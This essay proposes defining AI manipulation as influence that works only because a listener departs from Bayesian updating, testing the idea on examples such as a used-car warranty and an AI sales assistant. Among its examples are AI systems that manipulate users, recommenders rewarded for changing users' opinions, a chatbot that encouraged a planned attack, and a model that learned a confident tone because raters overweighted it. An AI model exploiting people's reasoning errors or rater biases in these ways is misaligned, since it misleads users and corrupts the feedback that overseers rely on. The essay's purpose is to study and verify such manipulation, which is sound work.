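# Defining AI manipulation as influence that exploits departures from Bayesian updating

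## Manipulation, persuasion and Bayesian updating

Manipulation is a kind of influence over what people believe or do. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which works by giving someone reasons, and from coercion, which works by force or the threat of it. They have long disagreed about where the boundaries lie. The disagreement now matters in practice, because hundreds of millions of people deal with AI-generated content every day, and anyone who wants to promise that an AI system will not manipulate its users has to know what counts as manipulation.

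One candidate definition of AI manipulation compares the person who received a message with an imagined reasoner who received the same message and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for learning from evidence. Under this definition, a message that persuaded the person was fair if it would also have persuaded the imagined reasoner, and manipulative if it succeeded only because the person doesn't reason that way.

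### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Rational persuasion is the easy case. For example, a woman plans to travel by train on Sunday, and a friend shows her the timetable. She sees that no train runs that day and books the bus instead.

In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) illustrates coercion with an employer who tells a worker to come in on Saturdays or lose the job. Sunstein points out that coercion is usually blunt and transparent. The threat works because the worker understands the situation.

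Manipulation is harder to illustrate with an undisputed example, but one of the cases Sunstein presents for judgement is useful. A company wants people to switch to its expensive credit card. Its advertisement emphasises the very low introductory rate, which lasts only a short time, and shows happy, elegant people with their new purchases. Suppose a customer signs up who would have declined if they had given the later rate its proper weight. The company has influenced this customer without threatening them or giving them a good reason to sign up.

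Many other tactics are also called manipulation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle lists guilt trips, charm, nagging, exaggeration and playing on fears, among others, and grants that not everyone will count every one of them as manipulation. Noggle also recounts a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation, somewhere between convincing the patient and forcing the drug on them.

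That patient is a problem for any definition based on how people revise their beliefs. The patient's beliefs may all be accurate, including the belief that the doctor will sulk, and a perfect reasoner who cared about the relationship might also take the drug. The same is true of the worker threatened with dismissal, but that result is welcome because the definition is meant to exclude coercion. The Bayesian standard therefore fits cases like the credit card, where someone weighs information badly, much better than it fits cases of pressure.

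### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a man about to buy a used car thinks there is a 20% chance that the gearbox is failing. This is his prior, the probability he gives the claim before any message arrives. In odds it is 1 to 4, meaning one chance that the gearbox is failing for every four that it is sound.

A mechanic now inspects the car and reports a failing gearbox. The inspection is good but imperfect. It flags 90% of failing gearboxes, and it also flags 15% of sound ones. A report of failure is therefore six times likelier if the gearbox really is failing than if it is sound, since 90 divided by 15 is 6. This number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule says to multiply:

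new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

which here gives 1/4 × 6 = 6/4. Odds of 6 to 4 are a probability of 60%. Revising a belief in this way is Bayesian updating. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the belief where it was, and a ratio below 1 pushes it down.

Many people would not end up at 60%. Experiments show that people often depart from Bayes' rule in systematic ways (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020, *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*). Some show base-rate neglect, which means they focus on the new evidence and give too little weight to how likely the thing was to begin with. In the extreme case, the car buyer would treat the 6 from the mechanic's report as the final odds, 6 to 1, and be about 86% sure that the gearbox is failing. Other people are too conservative and barely change their estimates after bad news.

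When evidence comes from somebody with an interest in the outcome, the likelihood ratio depends on how that speaker decides what to say. A salesman who calls every gearbox sound, whatever its condition, is as likely to say so of a bad one as of a good one, so the ratio is 1 and his assurance should not change the listener's belief. A listener's sender model is what the listener assumes about the speaker's habits. In an overview of formal theories of persuasion, Andrew Little (2023) describes a "fully rational, or Bayesian" listener as one who understands the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. The ideal listener imagined in the definition of manipulation is the same sort of reasoner.

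### The proposal

In one sentence: influence is manipulative when it succeeds only because the person does not update as a Bayesian would.

In the used car example, suppose the garage also sells a gearbox warranty that is worth buying only if the chance of failure is above 70%. The garage shows every customer the mechanic's report, whatever the result. An ideal listener with the buyer's prior reads the report, estimates a 60% chance of failure and declines the warranty. The real buyer neglects the base rate, estimates 86% and buys it. The sale depended on this mistake, so it counts as manipulation under the definition.

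If the seller cuts the price so that the warranty is worth buying at any chance of failure above 50%, both the ideal listener and the real customer buy it. The customer reasons just as badly as before, but the sale no longer depends on that, so the definition no longer counts it as manipulation. Influence is manipulative under this definition only if it depends on the listener's faulty reasoning.

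The definition also doesn't refer to the garage's intentions. A garage that had never heard of base-rate neglect would count as manipulative, just like one that had built its business on exploiting it, which many people will find harsh. Leaving out intentions is an advantage when the definition is applied to AI systems. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Christian Tarsney (2024) argues that a standard for AI should avoid attributing intentions, because it is controversial whether present systems have any, and because a system that can talk people into harmful choices is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

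"Succeeds" and "only because" need more precise definitions before anyone could apply the sentence to a real message, and there is more than one way to define them.

### Why a developer or verifier wants something this exact

If a developer guarantees that its assistant does not manipulate users, an outside verifier has to be able to tell whether a given message manipulated a given listener. The familiar idea that manipulation "bypasses reason" gives the verifier little help. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, included bypassed deliberation in an early definition of manipulation by AI systems but conceded that it is unclear what counts as bypassing. Their definition also covered faulty mental states and pressure, and they conceded that it was broad enough to include moving stories and jokes. Michael Klenk, in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*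 (2025), judges the bypassing idea harder to make measurable than its main rival, the idea that manipulation is hidden influence.

Later work has not settled on a replacement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that existing notions of manipulation tended to be either too vague to implement or hard to carry from one domain to another. Researchers still dispute how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by an international group of experts. The report also notes that the lack of a definition makes monitoring harder, because people must define manipulation before they can monitor AI outputs for it.

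Two experiments summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest that a verifier cannot replace the definition with a measure of how far people's beliefs move, because a large shift may just mean that the evidence was good. In one, with 2,190 participants, short conversations with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. In the other, with 1,242 participants, conversations with AI systems shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 points, compared with 9 points for conversations with other humans. The shifts from the AI conversations are almost the same size, but the second experiment measured deception, whereas the review describes the first as arguably beneficial.

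*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested four existing automated frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on conversations in which it also measured how far participants' beliefs moved. None of the four reliably predicted the size of the movement. Some text that looked manipulative had no measurable effect on beliefs, and the detectors missed some subtle steering that changed beliefs a good deal. The detectors may still be good at recognising manipulative language, which is a different task, but when they find none, that is only weak evidence that nobody was misled.

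Neither approach gives a figure for how far the message should have moved the person. The Bayesian definition does, at least in theory. The excess shift is the real person's belief minus the ideal listener's, measured in the direction the sender wanted. For the car buyer, it is 86 minus 60, or 26 points. The calculation is easy once the prior and the likelihoods are known, but most of the difficulty in using the definition is that they aren't given in an ordinary conversation.

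### Where the idea comes from

The definition appears to have no canonical source. Its component ideas come from several literatures and were mostly developed for other purposes.

Sunstein comes close to this definition in a passing remark that to understand manipulation, we need to know something about human psychology, including "how we depart from perfect rationality". The remark introduces a list of puzzle cases, one of which is the credit card. Sunstein offers the remark as advice for studying manipulation, not as a definition.

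Economists have supplied most of the mathematics. Bayesian persuasion is the theory of how a sender designs information to steer a listener who updates correctly and knows the sender's strategy. De Clippel and Zhang extended it to listeners who make mistakes. They showed that for a large class of errors, the listener's belief can be treated as a fixed distortion of the correct Bayesian one. The definition of manipulation relies on this comparison between actual and correct beliefs. They also warn against assuming that worse reasoners are easier to manipulate. A sender does best with a gullible listener who adopts any belief on offer and worst with a stubborn one who never updates, though neither updates correctly. Listeners therefore can't be classified as manipulable or safe in general, only with respect to a particular message.

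Some of this has begun to reach AI research. In a forum post titled *bayesian persuasion*, an economist new to the field suggested using the theory to think about persuasive AI. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares Bayesian and non-Bayesian listeners and concludes that an AI system optimised for one fixed model of human updating is not guaranteed to do best across all persuasion problems. This result is about the sender's success, but a verifier that replaces real users with a single standard model of human error would probably have similar trouble.

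The wording closest to the proposed definition comes from work on AI manipulation itself. El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues (2024) distinguish persuasion by facts and sound reasoning from manipulation, which takes advantage of cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresents information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on that distinction, adding that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny. Replacing "rational scrutiny" with "Bayesian updating" gives very nearly the proposed definition. The substitution matters because a likelihood ratio at least gives judges a number to argue over when they disagree about whether an argument withstood scrutiny.

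The proposal is also missing from one of the more thorough searches for a definition. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes reviews attempts in the AI alignment literature to separate good counsel from manipulation precisely enough to build the distinction into an AI's motives. One is to compare what a person wants with what they would have wanted had the AI done nothing. Another is to consider what an idealised copy of the person would conclude with unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes finds none of them adequate and suspects that no such definition exists. A test based on Bayes' rule would not have met his need, because his main worry is that an AI might change what people want, and Bayes' rule applies to beliefs and doesn't determine which desires a person should have.

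Tarsney's own definition is the closest in structure to the Bayesian one, but it comes with an argument against the Bayesian approach. Both definitions compare the real person with a better-placed version of the same person. For Tarsney, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs away from those they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices. In these conditions, the person has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think. Tarsney deliberately does not assume that they think well. He argues that nobody can know what a given human would believe under fully ideal conditions, so a definition that appeals to those conditions invites whoever applies it to put in their own opinions and call them rational.

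The objection applies because the ideal listener is about as idealised as a reasoner can be. It is weaker than it could be, since the ideal listener starts from the person's own prior rather than from what the developer thinks is true. But someone still has to estimate how likely the message was if the claim were true and if it were false, and an AI developer who makes those estimates has much room to decide which of its own messages were fair.

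## Writing the definition as a test

To apply the definition to a real message, a verifier records what the person believed beforehand, works out what an ideal listener with the same prior would believe after the message, and compares that with what the person came to believe. This procedure leaves several choices to the verifier, and different choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same message.

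### The comparison

Suppose a shop's AI sales assistant is talking to a customer about a device meant to stop snoring. The customer thinks there is a 10% chance it works. The assistant shows the customer a testimonial from a satisfied buyer. If the device works, 60% of buyers would write something like this. If it doesn't, 20% still would, because snoring sometimes improves by itself. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3. The ideal listener multiplies prior odds of 1 to 9 by 3 and gets 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance that the device works.

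The customer ends up at 60%. In symbols, the excess shift is

E = s × (q − q*)

where q is the customer's belief after the message, q* is the ideal listener's, and s is +1 if the sender wanted the belief to rise and −1 if the sender wanted it to fall. Here E is 35 points. The customer moved 50 points in total, and the evidence justified 15 of them.

Base-rate neglect could produce a jump like this. Economists often model it with Grether's rule, which Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, uses to study senders who can spread their information over time. In odds form, the rule is

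new odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. Base-rate neglect corresponds to an α below 1. The general rule gives the customer's 60% if β is 1 and α is about 0.32.

The rule also shows why it matters when the verifier records the prior. In the standard example of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge, Kobayashi proves that if the judge neglects base rates, the prosecutor does better with two steps than with one. The first step can contain no evidence, because the judge still updates on it and each update weakens the prior further. With the customer's value of α, an empty opening message would raise 10% to 33%, and the testimonial would then raise 33% to 71%. The ideal listener would ignore the empty message and end up at 25%.

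A verifier who measured the customer's belief just before the testimonial would find 33% and treat it as the customer's own opinion. They would calculate an excess shift of 11 points, but the excess over the whole conversation is 46. The verifier should therefore record the prior once, before the assistant has said anything relevant.

### Distance, action and mechanism

The simplest version of the test sets a limit on the excess shift. Under this distance version, a message is manipulative if

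E > d

for some limit d. If d is 10 points, the testimonial is manipulative. The distance version can detect a problem before the customer has spent any money, and it distinguishes large distortions from small ones.

Choosing d is difficult, however. Nobody updates exactly, so a limit of zero would classify any message that a listener slightly overrated as manipulative. A limit in percentage points also works badly for rare events. If an ideal listener would put the risk of a fatal side effect at 0.1% and a patient puts it at 2%, the excess is under two points, but the patient thinks death is twenty times as likely as the ideal listener would. Comparing odds would reveal this gap. In the snoring case, the customer's odds are 4.5 times the ideal listener's.

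To stay under the limit, an assistant would also have to predict the customer's reaction before sending a message. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, language models' predictions of how far people's beliefs would move correlated with the actual movements at about 0.3 to 0.5, but the predictions were systematically miscalibrated. A miscalibrated model could rank messages fairly well and still be wrong about which ones exceed a fixed limit.

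The action version looks at what the person does. If the device is worth buying above some probability t, the testimonial is manipulative when

q ≥ t > q*

which means that the customer buys and the ideal listener would not. (The customer's prior must also be below t, since otherwise the customer was going to buy anyway.) With t at 50%, the customer buys at 60% and the ideal listener declines at 25%, so the message is manipulative. As with the gearbox warranty, a lower price reverses the verdict. If the device is worth buying above 20%, both of them buy.

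This version fits the word "succeeds" in the original definition, and it excludes errors that make no difference. But if the customer's probability is 51% and the ideal listener's is 49%, that two-point excess is enough to classify the influence as manipulation.

The distance and action versions can also disagree because people sometimes act without changing their minds. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) compared simulated dialogues with and without Bayesian persuasion. Listeners accepted about equally often in both. With Bayesian persuasion, their stated beliefs moved substantially and accounted for most of the acceptance. Without it, their beliefs rose by only about 0.04, and the paper attributes the rest of the effect to framing. The dialogues without Bayesian persuasion would show almost no manipulation under the distance version, but could still count as manipulative under the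 action version if an ideal listener with the same goals would have refused.

The mechanism version asks why the sender chose the message. Write M(u) for the message the assistant would choose for a listener who updates by rule u. Then message m is manipulative if

M(customer's rule) = m and M(Bayes' rule) ≠ m

and the assistant switches because m would no longer get the result it wants. In words, the assistant sent the testimonial because the customer would overrate it. De Clippel and Zhang study how a listener's inference mistakes change the sender's best message, and the mechanism version looks for a change of this kind. If the threshold is 50% and the assistant also has good trial results on file, it would send an ideal listener the trial results, because a testimonial would not be enough. At a threshold of 20%, the testimonial persuades either listener, so the assistant has no reason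 to switch.

The mechanism version can count a failed attempt as manipulation. If the assistant picks the testimonial to exploit base-rate neglect and the customer ignores it, there is no excess shift and no sale, but the assistant chose it for the same reason. A definition that keeps the word "succeeds" needs a condition on the effect. The mechanism version also doesn't count it as manipulation when an assistant sends every customer the same testimonial whatever they are like, even though this misleads just as many people.

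A formal test from computer science shows what the ideal listener adds. For manipulation, Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, require that the listener's belief crosses a threshold, that the speaker intended this, and that the speaker concealed something. They model a conversation as a network of arguments that support or attack each other, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Concealment means, roughly, that the listener accepts each link in a chain of arguments without seeing that the speaker's remark bears on the conclusion. Their example is a real case in which a chatbot encouraged a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. When he asked why his plan was wise, the chatbot replied that he was very well trained. In their model, this reply removed his doubt about the chatbot's earlier approval and so strengthened his belief in the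 plan, although he never saw the reply as an argument for it.

The 0.3 threshold in that example applies to the belief itself. If the strengths are read as probabilities, a testimonial with a likelihood ratio of 4 would take an ideal listener from 10% to 31% and meet the belief condition without any error in reasoning. Brännström and colleagues therefore rely on intent and concealment to separate manipulation from good evidence. The Bayesian versions use the ideal listener for this, so an openly exploitative message can still be manipulative without any concealment.

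### What "only because" requires

If "only because" meant that the customer's mistake had to be the sole cause of the sale, hardly anything would be manipulative. The testimonial's evidence, correctly weighed, would take the customer from 10% to 25%. Base-rate neglect, without any evidence, would take them to 33%. The sale needed both to reach the 50% threshold, so the shop could always say that the evidence had contributed.

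A better reading is the "but for" test from law. Under this test, the message is manipulative because the sale would not have gone through without the customer's mistake, even though the evidence also helped. The action version already works this way.

"But for" tests have trouble when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the customer neglects base rates and also trusts anyone in a white coat, and either mistake alone would have led them to buy the device. If the verifier corrects only one mistake, the customer still buys, so neither mistake seems to matter. Comparing the customer with the ideal listener solves this, because the ideal listener makes neither mistake. The problem returns when there are two senders. If the assistant's message and an unrelated advertisement would each have persuaded the customer, removing the assistant's message doesn't change the outcome. A verifier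 can still conclude that the two together exploited the customer, but it is much less clear how to divide the responsibility.

The sender can have mixed reasons too. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. None of these reasons alone would be enough for her to donate. They define the intended outcomes as the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice. The charity also signs Alice up for its newsletter, but she doesn't intend this because it played no part in her decision.

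Suppose the assistant favours the testimonial because it is short, somewhat informative and overrated by customers, and would have sent something else if the testimonial had lacked any of these qualities. By the same reasoning, the overrating is one of the assistant's reasons, so the case satisfies the mechanism version. A developer might prefer a rule that requires the overrating to be the main reason, but that rule would need a way of weighing reasons against each other, which the definition doesn't supply.

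Partial causes are least troublesome for the distance version, which can simply report that 35 of the 50 points were excess.

### Whose likelihoods the ideal listener uses

The ideal listener starts from the customer's prior, so it may seem natural to give it the customer's likelihoods too. People are entitled to decide for themselves how much weight a testimonial deserves. This would also give the developer less room to decide its own verdicts.

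The test can fail to detect manipulation if it uses the customer's own likelihoods. A customer who jumps from 10% to 60% behaves like a Bayesian who thinks the testimonial is 13.5 times likelier if the device works than if it doesn't. If the verifier infers the customer's likelihoods from that jump, the ideal listener also arrives at 60% and the excess shift is zero. Kobayashi cites a result by Bohren and Hauser that many non-Bayesian rules produce the same beliefs as Bayes' rule applied to a false model of the evidence. Inferring likelihoods this way would give an excess shift of zero for most customers and most messages, so the assistant could send nearly anything and still pass.

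The alternative is to use the correct likelihoods, which here are the 60% and 20% of buyers who would really write a testimonial. *Misinterpreted Persuasion* (Sun, 2024) models a listener who sometimes mistakes one signal for another. If he knows this about himself and allows for it, the errors do him no harm, and the sender bears the whole loss from the missing information. If he doesn't know, he makes worse decisions and the sender benefits, because the listener asks for too little information. The unaware listener is misspecified, meaning that he applies Bayes' rule correctly to false assumptions. A sender who profited from his mistake would pass a test that used the listener's own likelihoods.

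Using correct likelihoods also has a drawback, because it makes the assistant responsible for people's false assumptions that it neither created nor knew about. One compromise is to ask people about the likelihoods before they see the message. If a customer says that such a testimonial is about three times as likely if the device works, and then reacts as if it were 13.5 times as likely, they have made a mistake by their own standards. This is feasible in an experiment, but few people would put up with it while shopping. For a deployed assistant, correct likelihoods seem like the safer default, as long as the developer has to show where they came from.

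### What the ideal listener knows about the sender

The ratio of 3 holds only if the assistant showed the comment of one randomly chosen buyer. But the shop would look through its buyers' comments and show a good one. If it has five buyers, the chance that at least one of them writes a testimonial is 99% when the device works and 67% when it doesn't. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and the ideal listener ends up at 14%. With twenty buyers, the shop can almost certainly find a testimonial either way, so the ratio is practically 1 and the ideal listener stays at 10%.

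The customer still goes to 60%, so if the ideal listener knows that the shop always finds a testimonial, the excess shift rises from 35 to 50 points. The discounted device then becomes a case of manipulation again, because the ideal listener would not buy it even at a threshold of 20%.

| Ideal listener's assumption | Its belief | Excess shift | Action version, threshold 50% | Action version, threshold 20% |
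|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random buyer's comment | 25% | 35 points | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| The shop always finds a testimonial | 10% | 50 points | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| The customer's implied ratio of 13.5 | 60% | 0 points | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |

Each row gives the assistant a different rule. Under the first, it may show a picked testimonial to anyone for whom the device is worth buying at 25%. The second allows this only if the customer then acts as the ideal listener would. In practice, the assistant would have to say that the shop picked the testimonial, or show a representative sample, and check that customers took notice. A disclosure makes no difference if the customer's estimate stays at 60%. The last row doesn't restrict the assistant.

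The best argument for modelling the sender is that the listener's evidence is "this shop chose to show me this testimonial". A listener who takes the testimonial at face value is calculating the probability of a different event. Little's overview, *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, also notes that persuading a fully rational listener can be impossible, and illustrates this with speakers who always want the same action.

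Experiments suggest that some people reason about the speaker. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) used a task in which a speaker must show one of five sticks and may want the listener to conclude that the sticks are long. Taken at face value, a fairly long stick supports that conclusion. But a listener who expects the speaker to show the longest stick can infer that the others are no longer, and may become less confident that the sticks are long. Weak evidence backfired only for participants who expected speakers to show the strongest evidence available. A lukewarm testimonial could likewise lower a suspicious ideal listener's probability below 10%.

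One objection is that the ideal listener may know things no customer could know. A customer who doesn't know how the shop picks its testimonials has not made a mistake in reasoning, so the difference between 60% and 10% mixes poor updating with ordinary ignorance. The ideal listener could instead be uncertain about the shop. If it gives equal chances to a shop that shows one random comment and a shop that always finds a testimonial, the ratio is 80 to 60, or about 1.3, and its belief is 13%. This seems fairer than assuming full knowledge, but somebody has to decide what chances to give each kind of shop.

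It is also unclear how many steps of suspicion to include. The customer may think about the assistant's aims, the assistant may anticipate this, and so on. In a pilot with simulated agents, *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* varied how many of these steps each side took. A listener with two steps of suspicion reduced the persuader's success rate from 0.97 to 0.33. If real people differ even roughly this much, a verifier could change many verdicts by adding one step to the ideal listener.

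Modelling the sender doesn't guarantee true beliefs either. In *Memory Manipulation*, Leung (2026) considers a manipulator who changes which past signals a person is likely to recall. The person is a Bayesian and corrects for this, so the manipulator cannot move the average belief. Yet a person with many memories can still become extremely confident of something false. The test would show no excess shift here, because the real person and the ideal listener agree.

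For an AI system, the most defensible choice is probably to assume that the ideal listener knows how the system actually selects its messages, wherever the developer could easily disclose this. The developer knows this or can find out, but the customer usually can't.

### Effect alone, or also the sender's aim

Like the one-sentence definition, the distance and action versions leave out the sender's reasons. The mechanism version includes the sender's aim, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that behaves covertly and harmfully once, while trying random actions during training. They think this behaviour is more or less accidental, even if the system's objective would reward it, and they consider a definition without intent too lax because it would call the behaviour manipulation. They also acknowledge that nobody agrees on how to measure intent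 or how much of it to require.

Definitions of manipulation by humans also differ on whether it requires intent. Carroll and colleagues contrast Susser and co-authors, who require the manipulator to act intentionally, with Baron, who requires only that the manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. In financial law, the US requires intent for market manipulation and the UK does not. Among evaluations of AI systems, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* includes an element of purpose and describes deception as deliberately causing false beliefs.

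For the shop's assistant, the choice matters most when a message misleads by accident. An effect-only rule would require the developer to withdraw the testimonial once it learned that customers overrate it, even if the assistant came to use it innocently. A mechanism-only rule would let the developer leave it up, which seems wrong for a product that talks to millions of people. Aim is more useful for predicting what the system will do next, since an assistant that looks for gaps will probably find new ones after the developer has removed this one.

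### Incentive and intent in AI systems

A system can meet the mechanism version without having anything like human intentions, because that version requires only that the choice of message depend on the listener's mistakes. The concepts of incentive and intent, from research on causal models, help make this precise.

A system's incentives come from how developers train it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a diagram with arrows from the system's decision to the things it affects, and from those things to the system's reward. The system can have what they call an instrumental control incentive on a variable if a path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Their example is a recommender rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the recommender may gain by changing those opinions.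 It might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict.

They also describe a way to remove this incentive. The developer rewards the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The recommender is then still rewarded for showing content the user already wants, but not for changing the user's opinions. The prediction has to be about the original user, and they suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if offered individually. The sales assistant could similarly be rewarded for the sales that an ideal listener would have agreed to. It would then gain nothing from a customer's exaggerated belief.

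An incentive to influence beliefs is too broad to serve as the test. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system for ordering maths exercises to help students learn has an incentive to change what the students believe, and would be useless without one. The mechanism version requires the path to the reward to run through the excess shift, so the diagram would need to separate the part of a belief that the evidence justifies from the part that it doesn't. An incentive also doesn't prove that the system acts on it, because the system may have had too little data or training to discover the opportunity. Everitt and colleagues add that the diagrams cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

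Intent concerns what the system does. Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed under it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

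Applied to the shop, this shows only that the assistant intends to make a sale, which is true of an honest salesperson too. To test the mechanism version, we need to change the model differently, by replacing the listener. In an example Ward and colleagues use to explain their method, a user likes either comedy or drama and watches anything that matches this taste or is addictive. A recommender rewarded for watch time does equally well by matching the user's taste or by always showing addictive content, so we can't tell from its reward which it is exploiting. If we replace this user with one who isn't tempted by addictive content, matching still works perfectly, but addictive content earns nothing. A recommender that stops showing addictive content at this point was relying on the user's weakness.

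A tester can run a rough version of this experiment on a language model, because changing the prompt changes the situation. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, using a definition of intent based only on behaviour. They guaranteed an outcome in the prompt and checked whether the response changed. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention. In another test, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana". It kept hinting when the user said "apple" and stopped once the user said "banana".

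A tester could do the same with the sales assistant by telling it that the customer gives hand-picked testimonials no more weight than they deserve. If the assistant then sends trial results instead of the testimonial, that is some evidence that it had been relying on the customer to give the testimonial too much weight. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the prompt may also suggest that the customer knows more, and even a good teacher explains things differently to an expert. The test requires changing only how the customer updates.

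Ward and colleagues ran into a problem like this. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to the text's subject or made it put more weight on avoiding harm.

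The test has a more serious gap when the selection happens during training, before the conversation. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and Carroll and colleagues mention that this may be because the human raters whose approval guides training are more likely to approve of confident answers. A model trained this way might use the same confident tone with everyone, including people it doesn't fool. It would then pass the test, because replacing the listener in the prompt would change nothing, even though it learned the tone because raters gave it too much weight. To detect this, a tester would have to train a second model with raters who update correctly and check whether the tone disappears. This is expensive, and it requires finding such raters or at least simulating them well.

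## What Bayesian updating protects a listener from

Every version of the test compares a real person with a Bayesian, though a developer could have chosen another benchmark, such as a sceptical shopper or an average user. The best reason to choose a Bayesian is that Bayes' rule, combined with a correct model of the sender, gives a listener guarantees that hold against any sender. Free information doesn't lower the listener's expected payoff, no sender can plan to move the listener's belief in a chosen direction on average, and the listener rarely becomes nearly certain of something false.

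### Free information does no harm

Suppose a failed gearbox in the used car costs £1,000 to repair, and the garage sells its warranty for £500. The warranty is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 50%. The buyer initially puts that chance at 20%, so without the mechanic's report he declines the warranty, and his expected repair bill is £200.

Of every 100 such cars, the mechanic flags 30, of which 18 have failing gearboxes and 12 have sound ones. If the mechanic flags this car, an ideal listener puts the chance of a failing gearbox at 60% and pays £500 for the warranty, which is less than the expected repair bill of £600. If the mechanic doesn't flag it, he puts the chance at about 3% and declines the warranty. His average cost is now £170, made up of £150 for warranties and £20 for failures the mechanic missed, so the report saves him £30 on average.

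It could never have been worth less than nothing. The buyer can always ignore the report and do what he would have done anyway, so he changes his decision only when the evidence makes the change look better. In symbols,

Σ P(e) × max U(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × U(a | e)

where e is a possible report, U(a | e) is the expected payoff of action a after that report, the sums run over reports, and "max" picks the best action. On the left, the listener chooses after seeing the report. On the right, they commit to one action beforehand.

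The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, using L. J. Savage's decision theory. Both men assumed that the listener learns something for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) extends the result to uncertain evidence. The statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem in the early 1950s. If someone could produce one report by adding random errors to another, then no Bayesian does better with the noisier report, whatever they have to decide.

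The guarantee covers only free information. Someone who learns the murderer's name from a book review gains true information but loses the pleasure of the novel. The act of finding out must also leave the facts unchanged. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false. The listener also needs precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible decision theories, the guarantee does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can say only that the risk is between 10% and 40%. A standard that allowed imprecise beliefs might be more realistic, but it would lack this protection.

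Base-rate neglect also removes this protection. If the warranty costs £700, an ideal listener declines it whatever the report says and pays £200 on average. A buyer who ignores the base rate buys it whenever the mechanic flags the car, and pays £230 on average. Even though the mechanic did an honest job, this buyer would have been £30 better off on average without the report.

### Nobody can plan to push the belief one way

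Before the mechanic reports, the ideal listener has a 30% chance of moving up to 60% and a 70% chance of moving down to about 3%. The average of these beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 20%, which is where he started. This is true of any message. If H is the claim and m a possible message, then

Σ P(m) × P(H | m) = Σ P(H and m) = P(H)

A Bayesian listener cannot expect the next message to raise their belief on average, because that expectation would already be a reason to raise it. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and some statistical tests of whether people update correctly are based on it.

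A sender who knows the truth can shift an ideal listener's average belief, but only toward the truth. The mechanic's reports leave the ideal listener, on average, 54% confident that the gearbox is failing when it is, and 11% confident when it is sound. In general, a sender cannot raise an ideal listener's average belief in a false claim.

The buyer who ignores the base rate ends up at 86% after a bad report and 11% after a good one, averaging 33%. A garage that wants its customers to worry about gearboxes can therefore raise their average belief by 13 points just by sharing every report honestly, which no garage could do to an ideal listener.

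### False certainty is rare

Suppose an ideal listener starts at even odds on a claim and then talks to a sender for as long as the sender likes. If the claim is false, the chance that the listener ever becomes 99% confident in it is at most 1 in 99.

To see why, stop the conversation when the listener first reaches 99%, and reveal the truth. The revelation is one more message, and it takes the belief to either 100% or 0%. By the martingale property, the average after this message must still be 99%, so the claim must be true in 99 of every 100 conversations that get this far. (If the belief jumps past 99%, the proportion is higher still.)

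Now imagine 198 conversations, 99 about true claims and 99 about false ones. At most 99 of the true claims can reach 99% confidence, and for every 99 true claims that do, there is on average at most one false one. So no more than 1 in 99 of the false claims gets there. For a prior p and a confidence level c, the same reasoning gives

chance of reaching c in a falsehood ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − c) / c)

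A listener who already leans towards the falsehood has less protection. From a prior of 90%, the limit is 1 in 11.

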